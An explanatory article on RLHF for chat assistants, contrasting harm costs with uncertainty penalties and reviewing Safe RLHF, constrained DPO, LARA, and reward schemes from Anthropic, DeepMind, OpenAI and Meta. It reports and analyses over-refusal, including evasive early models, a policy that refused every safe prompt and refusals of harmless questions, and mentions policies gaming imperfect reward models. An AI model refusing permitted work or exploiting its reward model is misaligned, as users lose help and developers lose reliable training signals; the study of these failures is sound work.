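# Separating the cost of harm from the penalty for uncertainty when training AI assistants

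## What are the two kinds of caution in training an assistant?

A chat assistant begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers train it further to answer questions instead of extending them. Much of this training relies on human judgements about which answers are better, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers who want a cautious assistant can alter this method in two ways. They can penalize an answer for the harm it is likely to do, or because the model that scores answers has little basis for scoring it. The two penalties are easy to confuse because both lower the scores of some answers and make them rarer, but they discourage different answers.

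### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions, largely by having it imitate example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called the reward model, that gives any answer a score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. In this last step, the language model is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and replies by drawing one at random according to those probabilities.

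The comparisons themselves are simple. A labeller reads a prompt with two answers, a and b, and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the labeller has a 50% chance of choosing either one. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores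 it two points below. The trained reward model can score answers that no labeller has read.

This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 4 does not mean "good enough". This hardly matters for picking the better of two answers, but it is awkward for harm, where a developer wants a line between acceptable and unacceptable. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a separate cost model for harm and set that line at zero.

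In the third step, the developer looks for the policy with the highest value of

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy, and π_ref the reference policy, usually the instruction-following model from the first step. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another: draw answers from the policy and average log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). If the two models are identical the result is zero. An answer to which the policy now gives ten times its old probability contributes log 10, or about 2.3, whenever it comes up. The constant β sets the price of this drift.

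Developers need a restraint like this because the reward model only approximates what people want. According to Lambert, without enough restraint the score typically keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines, for example because the policy drifts towards wordy, confident answers that the reward model scores too highly.

The objective has an exact solution, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, restate:

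π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Deducting c points from one answer makes it rarer relative to the others by a factor of exp(c/β). With β at 0.5, a one-point deduction makes the answer about 7.4 times rarer. The formula doesn't include the reason for a deduction, so a point off for harm has exactly the same effect on an answer as a point off for uncertainty. Any difference between the two depends on which answers lose points.

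The KL penalty also restrains the policy by keeping it close to the reference policy, but it doesn't measure harm or uncertainty. If the reference policy often gives a harmful answer, the KL penalty pushes the trained policy to keep giving it often.

### Charging for harm and charging for doubt

A harm cost is a deduction or limit that training applies to an answer because of its estimated harm. Suppose a user asks for a stronger bathroom cleaner and the assistant suggests mixing bleach with ammonia. A reward model for helpfulness might rate the answer well because it is fluent and on topic, but the mixture gives off toxic gas. A good cost model would give the answer a high harm score, and training would then make it rare.

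An uncertainty penalty is a deduction from an answer's score because the scoring model is unsure of that score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a form that is common to many versions of the idea (the letter u here replaces their α):

penalised score = r(x, y) − λ · u(x, y)

The term u estimates how unsure the reward model is about an answer, and λ sets how much that uncertainty lowers the score. Yu and colleagues use the formula to choose among finished answers, not to train a policy, but the deduction is the same. Suppose a user asks what compound interest is, and there are two candidate answers, neither of which could hurt anybody. The textbook explanation scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2. The other answer explains the idea through the rules of a village savings club. It scores 2.5 with an uncertainty of 1.0, because the reward model's training data contain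 little like it. The savings club answer has the higher raw score, but with λ at 1 the textbook answer leads by 1.8 to 1.5.

An ordinary reward model returns a single number with no margin of error, as Hahami and colleagues point out, so a developer has to obtain u in some other way. A common method is to train several reward models separately, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. The deduction is meant to stop the policy from gaining reward through the reward model's mistakes, which is a sensible aim that has nothing to do with harm. Hahami and colleagues add that the deduction is useful only to the extent that the estimate tracks real lack of knowledge.

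### Lack of knowledge and plain chance

"Uncertainty" covers two things that call for different remedies. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates them with a biased coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how often the coin lands heads, and more flips reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, or risk, is the randomness of the next flip, which remains however well one knows the coin.

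Epistemic uncertainty arises, for example, when a user asks a chat assistant whether a newly approved drug is safe to take with alcohol, and every comparison in the training data is older than the drug. Five separately trained cost models give the assistant's answer quite different harm scores. A few hundred labelled answers about the drug would probably bring the scores closer together.

Outcome risk is the real variation in how harmful answers turn out, from one prompt to the next and from one random draw to the next. Suppose an assistant receives thousands of questions about fasting. Most of its answers recommend moderation, but a few recommend a week without food, and some of the people asking have diabetes. Even if a perfect cost model scored every answer correctly, a few of the scores would be very bad. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023),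 a thesis on cautious decision-making by machines, notes that outcomes vary even under perfect knowledge of the process that produces them, and that methods which guard only against epistemic uncertainty don't account for the risk of a bad result in any single run. An uncertainty penalty would have no effect on the fasting answers if the scoring models all agreed on them.

The two can look identical in a single reported figure. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, sets out the standard way to separate them:

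total variance = variance between the models' predictions + average variance within each prediction

Suppose an ensemble predicts whether a labeller will prefer answer a to answer b. If every member returns 50%, the models agree and labellers really are split; the total variance is 0.25, all of it in the second term. If half the members return 0% and the other half 100%, the average and total variance are the same, but all the variance is in the first term, and more comparisons would resolve the models' disagreement. *RewardUQ* also notes that the usual Bradley-Terry set-up assumes the underlying score is fixed and only the labeller's choice is random, so any remaining doubt about the score counts as epistemic. Some researchers drop that assumption and let the score vary.

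### Four kinds of answer

An answer can be harmful or harmless and, independently, familiar or unfamiliar, which gives four cases. "Unfamiliar" means unlike the answers in the scoring models' training data, regardless of what the user knows.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A pancake recipe: no charge of either kind | A phishing email in a bank's name: harm cost only |
| **Unfamiliar** | Advice on repairing a 1930s harmonium: uncertainty penalty only | A fraud that exploits a payment app launched last month: both charges |

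A harm cost should act on the right-hand column, while an uncertainty penalty acts on the bottom row. Neither should affect the pancake example, and both should make the new fraud rarer.

The two kinds of caution give different results for the phishing email and the harmonium advice. If the training data include plenty of phishing emails, the scoring models will mostly agree on how to score another one. The uncertainty penalty is then close to zero, so a larger λ changes almost nothing. The harmonium advice endangers nobody, but it loses points because hardly any labeller ever compared two answers about harmoniums.

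An uncertainty penalty would be a fair substitute for a harm cost if nearly all unfamiliar answers were harmful, but there is little reason to expect that. The bottom row also includes answers about small languages, specialist trades and recent events, as well as better ways of explaining old things. Yu and colleagues make a related complaint about an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to typical ones. They think it penalises all unfamiliar answers equally and so blocks some that are only slightly unfamiliar and really better. They are concerned with correct answers to reasoning problems rather than with harm, but the answers they want to keep would belong in the same cell as the harmonium example.

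Both properties are of course matters of degree, and a real answer can fall anywhere between the cells.

### Why a refusal is a special answer

An assistant can decline any request, and a refusal always belongs at the top left of the table, beside the pancake recipe.

A refusal scores low on harm because it contains nothing that anyone could misuse. Dai and colleagues observe that a refusal can count as safe and still be unhelpful. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer complies fully, while the other declines and mentions the legal risks. They expect labellers to rank the first higher for helpfulness and the second higher for harmlessness.

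A refusal is also familiar text. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) treats the refusal statements in safety-training data as boilerplate, distinct from the rationale that follows them. The same sentence can be used to refuse the requests about the phishing email, the payment fraud and the harmonium. Scoring models assess the prompt and the answer together, so a stock refusal of a very odd request is not a wholly familiar pair, though its wording is still about as ordinary as text from an assistant gets.

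A stock refusal also usually gives the user little information. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways assistants decline. Its category for the extreme case is "bare non-compliance", in which the assistant gives no substantive reason. Another label covers replies that decline the request but supply other useful material. Refusals of this second kind can be quite informative, which makes them less of a stock phrase.

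Refusals are low in both harm and uncertainty, so refusing is an easy way to avoid larger penalties. Suppose the harmonium advice has a helpfulness score of 2 and an uncertainty of 1.5, while a refusal has a helpfulness score of −1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. With no penalty, the advice leads by three points. Each unit of λ reduces that lead by 1.4 points, so the refusal scores higher once λ passes about 2.1, even though no one has found the advice harmful. A harm penalty that is zero for harmless answers would preserve the three-point lead at any weight.

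An over-refusal is a refusal or evasive reply where a useful and harmless answer was possible. Uncertainty penalties are only one possible cause. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused, on ethical grounds, to answer a question about how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a running program. He blames the instructions given to the deployed models and the developers' data guidelines as well as the training. The models treated a harmless request as harmful, and a harm cost based on the same misjudgement would lead to the same refusals.

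Basing caution on the harmful column alone requires knowing which answers belong in that column. The table assumes we know this, but in training, a cost model has to estimate it from labelled examples, and it has the fewest examples for the bottom row.

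## How is a separate harm cost learned and enforced?

To penalize answers only for harm, a developer needs labels that record only harm. Ordinary preference labels mix harm with usefulness, because a labeller weighs both when picking the better of two answers. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues collected the two judgements separately and trained a scoring model on each. They then trained the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its estimated harm under a limit. This approach comes from safe reinforcement learning, where a system maximizes reward subject to limits on one or more costs. As far as Dai and colleagues know, they were the first to apply it to RLHF.

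### Separate labels

The labellers worked in two stages. First they checked a single answer to a prompt against 14 categories of harm, including violence, self-harm, privacy violations and financial crime. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Some categories are broad. One covers divisive topics and politics, and another covers non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying. In the second stage, labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harm, even when all the answers were safe or all were harmful. Each prompt had three to six answers, which gave three to 15 pairs.

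Early talks with the annotation team showed that labellers could find it hard to keep the two criteria apart, so Dai and colleagues wrote two guides. They kept 70 labellers from about 200 candidates, and all 70 had matched at least 90% of an answer key. They also rechecked at least a tenth of every batch.

The Safe RLHF researchers also had labellers judge the first-round answers by a single overall preference. Labellers agreed with one another on 61.65% of these judgements, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when asked about each separately. The researchers approved at least 90% of the labels from the separate questions, but less than 80% of those from the single question. This is probably because a single question requires each labeller to decide how much danger outweighs how much usefulness, and people decide this differently. A policy trained on the overall preference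 became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

The gain in agreement is useful but modest. Labellers still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements, so the cost model learns from noisy data.

### The cost model and its zero line

The cost model is a language model whose last layer Dai and colleagues replaced with one that outputs a single number, c. For a pair of answers, its loss is

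−log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(y₂))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the ranking loss of an ordinary reward model, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The other two are classification terms, which push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a harmless one a cost of −1. The ranking term is 0.05 and the classification terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total loss of 0.49. If both costs increase by 3, the ranking term stays the same because the costs still differ by 3. But the harmless answer now has a cost of 2, on the wrong side of zero, and the total loss rises to 2.18. The classification terms therefore determine where zero falls on the cost scale, which comparisons alone leave undetermined.

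Both parts of the loss fit the Bradley-Terry model. Each prompt can be given an imaginary borderline answer with a cost of zero. The probability that a real answer y is more harmful than this one is σ(c(y) − 0), or σ(c(y)). Labelling y harmful is then equivalent to judging it more harmful than the borderline answer. Nobody has to write the borderline answer, because the formula uses only its cost.

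On this reading, a cost of 2 means about an 88% chance that a labeller would call the answer harmful, and a cost of −3 means about 5%. The reading is approximate because the ranking term also affects the scores. A cost near zero is ambiguous, since the answer may be mildly harmful or the cost model may be unable to classify it.

The loss needs both the ranking and classification terms. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved far less. Without the classification terms, there is no way to check during training whether the policy meets its cost limit.

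They tested each round's cost model on labelled answers:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the more harmful of two answers | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Classifies an answer as harmful or harmless | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

After the first round, the cost model misclassified about one answer in seven. The drop in accuracy coincides with the introduction of red-team prompts, which researchers wrote to draw harmful answers from the latest policy, and answers to them were probably harder to judge. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed harms from false alarms. False alarms matter most for over-refusal, for example when a harmless answer scores badly because it contains an alarming word.

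### From every answer to the average answer

Ideally, the policy would maximize average helpfulness while every answer to every prompt had a cost of zero or less. Training cannot guarantee this. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to practically any text, including harmful text. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced the ideal with a limit on the average:

maximize the average of r(x, y), subject to: average of c(x, y) ≤ limit

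They set the limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the second and third.

A limit on the average cost is much weaker than a limit on every answer. Suppose nine answers have a cost of −4 each and a tenth has a cost of 15. The average is −2.1, which meets a limit of 0 although the tenth answer may be very harmful. A limit of −3 would rule out this mixture, but very safe answers could still offset dangerous ones. Later limits on single prompts or extreme harms are meant to fix this weakness.

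### How the multiplier rises and falls

To enforce the limit during training, Dai and colleagues used the Lagrangian method, a standard way to turn a constrained problem into one with an adjustable penalty. The combined objective is

average of r(x, y) − λ · (average of c(x, y) − limit)

Here λ is the multiplier, the price in helpfulness points of one point of harm. It is unrelated to the λ that set the weight of the uncertainty penalty, though both symbols are conventional. Training alternates between two steps. One improves the policy at the current price, and the other changes the price according to

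ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost − limit)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. The average cost is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. In the second and third rounds α was 0.04. If λ is 1 and the average cost is two points over the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. If the average is two points under the limit, λ falls to about 0.92. Because the rule adjusts the logarithm, λ always stays positive.

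The multiplier on the harm cost rises while the policy is too harmful and falls once the policy meets the limit. The decrease is meant to stop training from continuing to lower the harm cost at the expense of helpfulness. However, all prompts share one multiplier, so harm is weighted the same for a question about bread as for a question about explosives.

### The policy that results

For a fixed λ, the best policy has an exact formula, which Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in full. With the KL penalty included, and leaving out the limit, which is a constant, the objective for one prompt is

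Σ_y π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − λc(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Define a candidate policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) − λc(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substitute the right-hand side into the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, and what is left is

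β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*, or in short:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β)

The solution is the same as for ordinary RLHF, with r − λc in place of r. In the request for a stronger bathroom cleaner, the answer that recommends bleach and ammonia has a helpfulness score of 3 and a cost of 4, while one that recommends baking soda has a score of 2 and a cost of −3. If β is 1 and λ is 0, training multiplies the odds of the bleach answer over the baking soda answer by e, about 2.7, relative to the reference policy. If λ is 1 instead, the net scores are −1 for bleach and 5 for baking soda, and training multiplies the odds in favour of baking soda by about 400.

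The formula uses one helpfulness score and one cost for each answer, with no term for uncertainty. It therefore treats two answers with the same scores identically, even if five separately trained cost models would agree about one and disagree widely about the other. The advice on repairing a 1930s harmonium is not penalized for being unusual, as a developer who wants to target harm would hope. But the new payment-app fraud is not penalized for being unusual either, so if the cost model was never trained on anything like it and scores it below zero, the formula does not discourage the policy from producing it.

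The harm cost can still favour refusals, because a cost below zero raises a response's total score. Suppose the harmonium advice has a helpfulness score of 2 and a cost of −2, while a refusal scores −1 for helpfulness and −6 for cost. The cost model counts both as harmless. The advice leads by three points on helpfulness, but each unit of λ reduces that lead by four, so the refusal scores higher once λ passes 0.75. Safe RLHF's main safeguard against this is that λ can fall, but λ responds to the average cost over all prompts rather than to any single prompt.

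Dai and colleagues' actual training differed slightly from the formula. They divided the combined objective by 1 + λ and split the KL penalty between the reward and the cost. The exponent then becomes 2(r − λc) / (β(1 + λ)), so as λ rises, weight shifts from helpfulness to avoiding harm without the total weight growing indefinitely. They also mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples, which the formula leaves out.

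### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model whose answers to their evaluation prompts were split almost evenly between the two sides of the zero line. They ran the whole procedure three times, collecting fresh labels and training new scoring models each time, and called the resulting policies Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Labellers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

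They also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers in pairs, and turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B were:

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | +363.86 | +237.98 |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |

On the usual chess scale, a lead of 364 points corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 points to about 80%. The policy therefore became safer without becoming less helpful overall, at least on these prompts.

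The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets and a tenth of the red-team prompts, so it leaned heavily towards sensitive requests. GPT-4 may also rate safer models as more helpful. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) suspect this in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, because helpfulness and harmlessness rose together when GPT-4 judged several models on similar prompts. Human judges also saw a large gain in helpfulness, so such a bias cannot explain the whole result.

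Dai and colleagues say they wanted a model that was "helpful, safe, and willing to respond", but they don't report how often models trained with Safe RLHF refuse harmless prompts. The helpfulness scores make blanket refusal unlikely. However, the published averages don't isolate harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, so we can't tell from them how often Beaver-v3 refuses such questions.

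A separate cost model can only be as precise as the definition of harm behind its labels, and Dai and colleagues used a broad one. In one of their published examples, the red-team prompt is a request to explain the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 gave several arguments, such as less crowded schools, and they list this as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 declined and argued for education for all. Many people would see that as an improvement, but to a student preparing one side of a debate it would be an over-refusal.

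### Does the price need to move?

Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but fell short of Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B.

This is a little surprising, because the formula for the best policy implies that a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's settled value should lead to the same policy. Perhaps the right weight lay between two of the tested values. Or perhaps a weight that changes during training leads to a different policy, since real training stops well short of the exact solution. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it does show that guessing the weight is hard. The right value also depends on the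 scales of the two scoring models, so a developer can't just copy it from another project.

### Other ways to enforce the limit

Safe RLHF takes a lot of compute because it needs a reward model and a cost model in addition to the policy. Reinforcement learning can also be unstable. Several later methods keep the separate harm cost but change how the policy is optimized.

Two of them build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning. DPO uses the exact solution in reverse. For ordinary RLHF, the solution implies

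r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that is the same for every answer to x

The last term cancels in any comparison of two answers, so a developer can fit the policy's own probabilities to the labellers' choices, much as one would fit a reward model.

No labeller has compared answers by r − λc, the reward minus the weighted harm cost, so Liu and colleagues score 15,000 existing pairs with trained reward and cost models. In each pair, they mark the answer with the higher r − λc as preferred, then run DPO on the result. Next they sample four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, estimate the average cost and adjust λ. They then relabel the pairs with the new λ and repeat. In their experiment, λ settled at about 0.4, and the whole procedure ran on a single graphics processor.

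They compared the resulting models with DPO for helpfulness alone and with Beaver-v1, using five answers to each of 2,000 test prompts:

| Model | Average helpfulness score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Liu and colleagues consider the model with λ at 0.4 the best because it has the highest helpfulness score among those that meet the limit of zero. But the comparison with Beaver-v1 isn't fair, because their models started from Llama 2, a stronger base than Beaver-v1's Alpaca-7B, and the same scoring models that labelled their training pairs also graded the results.

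The winning model also shows that a limit on the average cost guarantees little about individual answers. Its costs average −0.58, with a standard deviation of 16.70. If they followed a bell curve, nearly half of the answers would have costs above zero. They may not follow one, but Liu and colleagues do report more harmful answers than at λ = 1, and one of their samples is a step-by-step reply to a request for help with smuggling.

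Du and colleagues reduce the number of trained models from three to two. They first train a helpful policy, π_r, with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. Its probabilities already contain the helpfulness scores, so they don't need a separate reward model. They then fit the final policy to the harm comparisons. In effect, this fits the relation

π*(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x) · exp(−λc(x, y) / β)

which is the earlier formula with the helpfulness part folded into π_r. The second stage starts from what the helpful policy would say and makes the harmful answers rarer.

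The simplest version of the method uses a fixed λ. A second version uses a published cost model to adjust λ during a further training run of less than an hour. In that run, λ first rose and then fell, as expected from the theory. When scored by published reward and cost models, both versions beat the rival methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the standard Safe RLHF test prompts, Beaver-v3 did better than both versions but used much more memory.

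Du and colleagues also prove bounds on how far their method can fall short in helpfulness or exceed the limit on harm. The bounds are loose where the comparison data cover the possible answers poorly. The researchers propose a variant for developers who can collect new labels during training. It gives poorly covered answers a bonus, the opposite of an uncertainty penalty, so that labellers see more of them. Their reported experiments don't include this variant.

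The most recent of these methods, from July 2026, leaves the language model's weights alone. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the trade-off while the model is generating. Their method, LARA, draws several answers from the unmodified model for each of a small set of prompts, scores them for helpfulness and harm, and uses the scores to find the right λ. The search is easy because the average cost under the best policy can only fall or stay level as λ rises:

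change in average cost per unit of λ = −(average variance of cost within a prompt) / β

If the average cost is too high at one value of λ, the right value must be larger, so the search can halve the remaining range at each step. The developer then passes r − λc to any existing method that steers generation by a score. The simplest is best-of-N, which generates N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score.

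Chittepu and colleagues tie λ exactly to the limit on average cost only for methods that score complete answers. For methods that steer the model word by word, they call the link a heuristic. In their best-of-N tests on two models of about three billion parameters, values of λ below the calculated one exceeded the limit, while higher values met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still had the best balance of all the methods they compared. A developer would choose LARA to avoid retraining, but would have to generate and score several answers to each request.

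Chittepu and colleagues' results depended on the judge they used. With GPT-4o-mini, changing λ made little difference to best-of-N. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models, which supports the suspicion that general-purpose judges blend the two qualities. They therefore prefer the dedicated models for measuring the trade-off, although these models come from the Safe RLHF project and may share the blind spots of its labels.

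LARA also relies on the calibration prompts resembling what users later ask. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher resulting values. This allows for uncertainty about how much weight to give harm, but it raises that weight equally for every answer, whether or not the cost model has seen anything similar.

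## How have AI developers combined helpfulness and harm scores in their own assistants?

Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm and looks for the most helpful policy within it. Between 2022 and 2025, AI companies published other methods for their own assistants. Anthropic trained one model to score both helpfulness and harm, DeepMind and OpenAI added separate scores together, Meta switched between the two scores, and OpenAI later multiplied them.

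An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A user asks how thieves steal cars that unlock without a key. The assistant could refuse flatly, describe the known methods in general terms with advice on prevention, or give step-by-step instructions. Suppose the scoring models return these values, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.00 |
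| General account | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The safety score is an inverted harm cost, so 1 means that the scoring model detected no harm. Most developers would probably want the general account to score highest.

### One score for both qualities

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a single reward model on two sets of comparisons. For one set, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. The crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The policy's reward was the reward model's score minus a small KL penalty.

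This reward has no separate term for harm, so the developer can adjust the trade-off only through the reward model's training. One way is to change the share of each kind of comparison. Another is to weight the losses:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

This λ controls how closely the reward model fits the harmlessness comparisons, unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, which sets how heavily harm counts against a reply. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the most helpful reply to a harmful request, such as one for help robbing a bank, is also the most harmful.

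Early versions of the assistant were evasive. They gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. The assistant's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were ordinary. Replying "I can't answer that" to a harmful request is probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score, and it is easier to learn than giving a helpful answer.

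The data collection made the assistant's evasiveness worse. Crowdworkers always continued with the more harmful response, so the data contained few sophisticated replies to harmful requests after the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain the problem with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called acting as a "hostage negotiator". They partly fixed the evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

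A separate cost model might not have prevented this, because a harm cost can also favour bare refusals. But the blended score did reduce harm. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the earlier models trained on both datasets were significantly more harmless than those trained on helpfulness data alone.

### Adding the scores

DeepMind's Sparrow was a chat assistant that could search the web. To train it, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Participants tried to make the assistant break a particular rule and then reported whether it had. The researchers used these reports to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that the assistant has followed each rule. They trained preference models separately on people's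 choices between replies. The policy's reward was

R = preference score + average of the rule scores − penalties for length and bad formatting

They rescaled the preference and rule scores to comparable ranges before adding them.

Averaging over many rules means that breaking one rule lowers the total score only slightly. If a violation lowers one rule's rescaled score by five points and there are 23 rules, the total falls by about 0.22, which a slightly more appealing reply can offset. A stock refusal can also lose points, because one of the rules requires the assistant to address the user's queries clearly.

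Even so, when people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in only 8% of conversations. The combined reward and training on adversarial conversations both contributed to this. Violations did not fall for some rules, including those on insults, stereotypes, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that one reason is a shortage of data, since they limited the collection of upsetting material to protect participants. They had 562 ratings for the rule against insults, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

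In a simple sum, h + w · s, the weight w determines which response scores highest. In the car theft example, the general account scores highest if w is 1. The full instructions score highest if w is below about 0.6, and the refusal does if w is above 10, because it is very slightly safer.

OpenAI later fitted such weights to examples. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used

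R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

Each φᵢ is usually the probability, according to a grading model, that a simple statement about the answer is true. One such statement is that the answer contains a short apology, and another is that it criticizes the user. The researchers first decide whether a request calls for a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or compliance, and each type has its own rules. They then generate four answers of known rank to each request and choose the weights that minimize the average of

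max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

over pairs of answers. This loss is zero only when the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose a refusal should win but has a helpfulness score of 1, while a harmful answer has a score of 4. The rules must then favour the refusal by at least four points. If they favour it by exactly four, and the policy later finds a similar harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 6, the harmful answer wins by a point. Fitting the weights therefore protects against helpful but harmful answers only up to roughly the scores in the fitting data.

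In a simplified version of the rules, Mu and colleagues rank a partial answer according to the type of request. If the request calls for a firm refusal, any answer that responds to even part of it goes in the bottom tier. If the request calls for compliance, a partial answer goes in the middle tier and a refusal goes in the bottom tier. The same general account of car theft could therefore be unacceptable for one type of request and merely incomplete for the other.

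The researchers compared three ways of training a large model, using human judgements of its answers:

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.00% | 84.70% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% |

Rule-based rewards removed most of the over-refusals that came with the human safety data, but they let through some unsafe answers. The test was small, with 283 requests that called for compliance and 70 that called for a firm refusal, and the judges were members of the research team. On 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, an automated check found no disallowed content in 96.03% of answers with rule-based rewards, compared with 99.82% with human safety data.

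The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on the human safety data had a worse problem, refusing every safe prompt in the evaluation set. Only a third of the safe prompts in the reward model's training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding refusals as examples of bad answers to safe prompts.

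### Switching between scores

Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and used one score at a time. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its open chat models, gives the rule:

R = s if the prompt is tagged as sensitive, or if s < 0.15

R = h otherwise

Training then converts the chosen score to an unbounded scale, standardizes it and subtracts a KL penalty.

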